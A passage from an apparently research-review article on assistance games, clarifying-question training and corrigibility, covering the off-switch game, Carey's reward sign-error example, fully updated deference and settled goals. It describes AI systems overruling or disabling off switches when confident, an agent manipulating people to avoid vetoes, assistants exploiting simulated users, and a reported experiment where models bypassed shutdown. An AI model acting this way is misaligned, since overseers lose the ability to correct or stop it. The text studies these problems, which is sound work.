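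Participants answered about two fewer questions with the trained model, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. They may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, or because long questions were tiresome. The shorter sessions suggest that the trained model saved participants time, but the study didn't measure mental effort.

### Training on the assistance game itself

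The image task has the main parts of an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* applies the framework more directly in Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together but only the person can see the plan. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to learn the plan from what the person builds and removes.

The plan is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant could build a house when it was given the plan, but it barely helped when it wasn't. They think this is because it had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong,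 so it learned to place few or none.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a board-game program that combines a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts the person's next action and the reward for each possible action. The reward for placing a block depends on whether the plan has that block there, so predicting the reward amounts to predicting part of the plan. The search uses these predictions to choose actions while the plan is still uncertain.

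Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated builder on houses that they had not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions that real people needed. Participants rated it as much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and almost as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person removed one block, it removed the others at that height, as we would expect if it treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan.

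Applying the method to language assistants would be harder. In Minecraft, a program can score each block against a known plan, but there is no comparable score for each sentence of a difficult email. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would also need a good model of how people write and respond, since training with a poor one could lead it to misunderstand them. Finally, the search would have to cover possible messages, which far outnumber the roughly 20,000 actions in this version of Minecraft, most of which are impossible at any given moment.

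### What simulated users teach

All of these methods that use reinforcement learning need a simulated user, because training takes far more conversations than people could provide. Pranav M R and colleagues used roughly 150,000 conversations. The model learns which questions work on the simulator, and these may not work on people.

In the first example, asking about price or time scores 0.8 if the traveller always answers correctly. If answers were right only 70 per cent of the time, the score would fall to 0.5, below the 0.6 for booking at once. An assistant trained with simulated travellers who always answer correctly would therefore ask real travellers too often.

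Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulator reveals the user's goal in reply to a vague question, the clarifier can earn the reward without learning to ask good questions. Their simulator gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. But real people often volunteer information, so a clarifier trained this way may ask several narrow questions where one open question would do.

Pranav M R and colleagues checked for this kind of exploitation by having a language model examine 667 of the simulated user's answers to the trained assistant. The simulated user volunteered only 1 per cent of the hidden details in those answers, and the assistant had asked about the rest at least in general terms. But 31 per cent of the answers revealed two or more, although the simulator was supposed to reveal one at a time. The assistant could therefore gain from broad questions, and the simulated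 users' patience didn't depend on a question's length. This may explain why its questions became longer. The model that examined the answers also played the user, so it may have made some of the same errors in both roles.

The simulated user can change how good a questioner appears to be. Montazeralghaem and colleagues got better results from the same questioner after fine-tuning the simulated user, because the original one sometimes failed to find answers that were in the profile. CLARITI's simulated users knew only what was in the full bug report. A real user might be able to run a test and report the result, or might not understand a question that the report answers.

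The study with people is the best evidence that training on simulated users can transfer to real ones. Training made the assistant ask simulated users more questions when it could decide when to stop, but real people, who decided for themselves when to stop, answered fewer. The simulator drew each user's patience at random, so it couldn't represent someone who stops because they have said enough. Pranav M R and colleagues propose making patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

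### Inference or habit

Training on rewards for whole conversations can in theory produce a Bayesian policy. But a fixed routine, like the one Bose and colleagues' trained model followed in mathematics, can score almost as well if most users need to be asked the same questions.

Models trained with the newer methods adapt to some extent. CIGAsk asked for clarification on only 5.6 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test it had not trained on, so it hadn't learned to ask all the time. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier on shop tasks, and it also helped with airline tasks. These results show that the models respond to signs that something is missing. A model could learn to do this without estimating how probable each interpretation is or how bad a mistake would be.

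Changing the penalty for asking a question would test this more directly. Suppose a model has trained on travellers for whom asking carries a penalty of 0.2 and an answer would be worth 0.27, as in the earlier example. It should normally ask, but if the prompt says that this traveller is in a meeting and the penalty is 0.3, it should book without asking. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, mentioned by Li and colleagues, that uses a cost coefficient to steer how the model asks. Following that coefficient would be stronger evidence that the model weighs penalties if it also responded correctly to values outside its training range, or to a change in the penalty for a mistake.

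A tester could also change the mix of users. If the tester states in the prompt that 90 per cent of a company's travellers are price-minded, a reliable answer is worth only 0.1 and the model should stop asking. The prompt has to include this information, because a Bayesian that didn't know about the change would be right to keep using its old prior. A model that failed to recognise an entirely new kind of user could still be Bayesian, because its prior might have excluded that kind.

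A third test uses answers that contradict the prior. Suppose 95 per cent of a company's travellers are time-minded, but one of them requests the cheapest flight. If such requests reflect what the traveller wants 99 per cent of the time, the probability of "price-minded" rises from 0.05 to 0.84, and the assistant should book the cheap flight. If they are right only 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because staff reuse an old form, the probability rises only to 0.32. The assistant should then check, because a second, independent answer of the same reliability would raise the chance of a correct booking from 0.68 to 0.90, slightly more than the 0.2 increase needed to justify asking. An assistant that had only learned to ask when a request omits something would book the cheap flight in both cases, because the request omits nothing.

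## Deferring to the user, and wrong models of the user

An assistant that checks an unusual request before booking leaves the final decision to the traveller. Some researchers hope the same reasoning could keep far more powerful machines under human control, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, under which a system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives to resist one.

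### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this hope as a small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering one action. The human knows the action's value, U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

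Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision one time in five, a good action goes ahead 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so it is still the best option. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

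| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −11.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.60 | −2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

With the fallible human, the robot should wait if it believes the probability that the action is good is between 1/3 and 8/9. It should switch itself off if the probability is lower, and act without permission if it is higher. If the robot is certain the action is good, the expected value is 10 for acting and 8 for waiting.

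Waiting amounts to asking a yes-or-no question, and its value comes from what the answer reveals about U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, halfway between acting and switching off, and the robot would have no reason to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always gains by waiting for a rational human if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve, they also derive how much it gains from a fallible human:

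Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope. C is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if those decisions were random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's decisions would give little information about how well it was driving.

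Designers can make a robot safer by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the added uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the helper is wrong about the user

The robot in the table compares its options using its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 0.95. If the human errs one time in five, the robot expects 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from waiting, so it acts. The human then gets −2 on average, instead of the 3.2 that waiting would have given.

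A wrong user model can do similar damage. Suppose the robot correctly gives the action a 0.8 chance of being right but thinks the human is only guessing. It calculates an expected value of 2 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it acts, although waiting is actually worth 5.6. Overestimating the human is less dangerous in this game. A robot that is correctly 95 per cent sure of the action, but wrongly thinks the human never makes mistakes, will wait. This lowers the expected value from 8.5 to 7.4, but the human keeps control.

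*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.) In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case in ten, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it calculate the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ.

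The faulty robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that path to the safe one whatever θ is. The robot can still learn about θ from the human's orders, but nothing it could learn would make it obey. The fault and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown button to the risky path does not help, because the robot sees no reason to obey that order either.

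This robot is uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it, but it is certain of a reward formula that is wrong. One could also give it a prior over formulas, but Carey replies that it would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that computing such a belief is intractable.

He also considers forcing the robot to shut down when told. The human can then order the safe path and, if the robot takes the risky one, order it to shut down. This restores a positive expected value of 0.9. But the robot will avoid the button if it can find a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

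Milli and colleagues propose another remedy, which Carey discusses, in which the robot tests its own model. The robot follows orders for a trial period and keeps deferring afterwards if its model failed to predict them. This catches some errors, but not one in which the robot mistakes two different actions for the same one. Such a robot would believe it had predicted every order correctly, then carry out the worse action each time.

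Carey chose the fault rate and the payoffs in his examples, so they prove that these failures are possible but not that they are common. They also show that the off-switch theorem can't replace a working off switch. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has a slight incentive to keep. He thinks such a system could fit within an assistance game, but doesn't work out how to design it.

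### When the user has no way to signal

Reading the user's actions too literally can also make a helper impossible to correct. In the block-building example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, starting with the human. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

A human who wants A will put the first block at the side. A human who wants B can put it at the side or on top, so a literal-minded robot assumes that they choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, seeing the first block at the side raises that probability to 2b ÷ (1 + b). A prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot still expects B and puts its own block on top. If the human puts the first block on top, the robot concludes that they want B and adds one at the side. Both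 first moves lead to B, so a human who wants A can't get it. This happens whenever the robot's prior for B is above two thirds.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that removes all doubt. So if the block is at the side, the robot can infer after one move that the human wants A, whatever its prior. The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy when each goal has its own distinguishing action and the human loses nothing by using that action as a signal. The proof assumes that the human approaches perfect rationality.

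People who don't know the convention could be worse off with a robot that reads their actions as signals. Suppose 20 per cent of people want A, and those who want B choose between the two positions at random. The literal robot builds the right shape for everyone who wants B, or 80 per cent of people. The robot that reads actions as signals satisfies everyone who wants A but only half of those who want B, or 60 per cent in total. According to the paper, reading actions as signals still makes the robot more responsive to the human, even if its assumption about the human is inaccurate. This helps someone who has learned how the robot interprets them. With a new user, an assistant that can talk could avoid the problem by asking what they want.

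### When the helper has finished learning

Even with a correct model, the incentive to defer shrinks as the helper learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In the earlier flight example, a refusal after two cheap choices made the assistant switch to the fast flight. After ten cheap choices, the odds that the traveller is price-minded are about 18,000 to 1. The same refusal divides those odds by 18, to about 1,000 to 1, so the assistant should overrule the traveller if it can.

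Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose that in their game the robot can consult a record that is right 95 per cent of the time, while the human is right 80 per cent of the time. Acting on the record is worth 5.3, compared with 3.2 for waiting for the human. After reading the record, the robot's probability that the action is good is either 0.97 or 0.07. Both are outside the range in which waiting is best, so the robot does better by deciding without the human.

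If the robot's probabilities are right, overruling the human gives the human a better result on average. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which those probabilities are wrong, and a robot with a sign error would be just as confident in them.

A better reply is that a good model of a person should never become so certain, because people change. Suppose the flight assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the traveller's priorities have changed since the last trip. Its belief in "price-minded" before a new trip then can't exceed 0.95, and a refusal lowers it to 0.51 or less. With the original utilities and no meeting at stake, that makes the fast flight the better booking. With a 1 per cent chance of change, however, the belief could stay as high as 0.85 after a refusal, and the assistant would persist. Whether it defers therefore depends on the estimated chance of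 change, which someone has to set correctly.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls a goal settled if the agent thinks that a human override could neither tell it anything about the goal nor correct its errors. Such an agent expects to achieve less of its goal whenever an override is possible. An agent with the settled goal of human welfare would not want to harm people, but it could still gain from making them less likely to use their veto, perhaps by influencing them or making itself indispensable. If the agent is uncertain about its goal, the incentive can reverse, as in the off-switch game. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in practice.

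His definition points to another reason to defer. A helper that knows exactly what someone wants may still doubt its own competence or lack a fact that the person has. For example, a flight assistant might be certain that a traveller wants the cheapest ticket but not know that the airline has just cancelled that flight. Conversely, when the helper knows something the user doesn't, the user's refusal is weaker evidence that the booking is bad. An assistant that can talk can then explain what it knows and let the user decide again.

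### Choices that people can't rank

The human's apparent mistakes may come from how the helper collected its evidence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone with incomplete preferences, like the person in the earlier example who could not rank political freedom against material security. If forced to choose, this person may choose differently on different days. A helper that assumes the person ranks all options on a single scale will interpret the changing choices as mistakes.

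Suppose a traveller can't rank a job abroad against staying near family, and chooses the job 60 per cent of the time when forced to pick. A helper might conclude that the traveller errs 40 per cent of the time and apply that rate to other decisions. In the off-switch game with a 0.8 chance that the action is good, waiting would then seem to be worth 3.2 and acting 4. The helper would stop deferring to the traveller, even though neither choice was an error.

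Benavoli and colleagues prove that for a helper certain of the person's utilities, deferring to someone who seems error-prone in this way is never the best choice. If the person can answer "I can't compare these" and is otherwise rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. They point out that developers collecting comparisons to train language models usually require people to pick one of two answers.

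That result is a good reason to let people decline to choose, but it doesn't show that forced choices always make a helper resist correction. An uncertain helper may still defer to an error-prone person, as the off-switch table shows. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences on a single scale, a program that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never calculated that deferring was best, while three programs that approximated the full posterior sometimes did. Whether a program approximated the posterior mattered much more than how well it did so.

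### Where a language model's deference comes from

A chat assistant may accept a correction for reasons other than uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other ways to make a machine accept shutdown. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown, or build it to plan as if shutdown will never happen. A simpler possibility for language models is that training rewarded them for deferring.

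OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents describing how each company wants its models to behave. A developer could write a rule such as "stop when the user objects" into such a document and train a model to follow it. The rule would show what the developer intended, but not whether the model had learned to estimate what its user wants. In many conversations, a model that had learned only the rule would behave just like an uncertain helper, but the two should differ in the following situations.

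| Situation | Helper that defers because it is uncertain | Helper that has learned "stop when the user objects" |
|---|---|---|
| it has strong evidence of what the user wants | may overrule an objection | stops |
| the user often makes mistakes | gives objections less weight | stops |
| its model of the user is wrong | may overrule a justified objection | stops |
| the user has not objected, but the action is risky | may wait for approval | goes ahead |

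The rule is safer when the helper's beliefs are wrong, because following it does not depend on those beliefs. But it doesn't protect the user until they notice a problem, and a trained model may not follow it in situations unlike those in its training.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a helper that both gives a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal and relies on uncertainty about what the user wants for the rest of its work. Strict priority means that no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. With a large fixed reward for complying, enough tasks could. If complying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a helper with eleven tasks left gains more by ignoring the instruction. They leave open how to build strict priority into a real system.

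They also describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with language models that could act on a computer. A model had several tasks to complete and was warned that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

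Neither explanation of deference fits this behaviour well. A helper uncertain about what people want should have little doubt after a plain instruction to allow shutdown, and a model that had learned to obey such instructions should follow them at least as reliably in the system prompt as in a user message. The models may have given too much weight to finishing the tasks, but the behaviour alone can't establish that. They date from 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

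Research on agents connects uncertainty with deference more directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a standard rule that a model should defer when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. A very unsure model should therefore still act if the expert would do no better. The paper adds that deferring is most valuable before the agent commits to a course of action, since later help may come after the damage is done. It cites Edwards and Schuster (2026), whose coding agents ask clarifying questions when they are uncertain about incomplete instructions.

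In a system like that, the designers built in the link between uncertainty and asking, so its success doesn't show that language models make that link on their own. The studies of unaided agents are better evidence that they do, because some of those agents asked more often when a request was more ambiguous. But asking about a gap in a request is different from deferring when a user objects to a plan. To test whether deference depends on uncertainty, an experimenter would have to vary how sure the model is about what the user wants while keeping the objection the same.

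In the flight example, one assistant sees a traveller choose two cheap flights and another sees ten. Both know that the traveller's tastes are fixed, and both know how often each kind of traveller refuses a cheap flight by mistake. Each then proposes a cheap flight, and the traveller refuses without giving a reason. An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain should switch to the fast flight after two choices but keep proposing the cheap one after ten. An assistant that has learned to stop when the user objects should drop the cheap flight in both cases.
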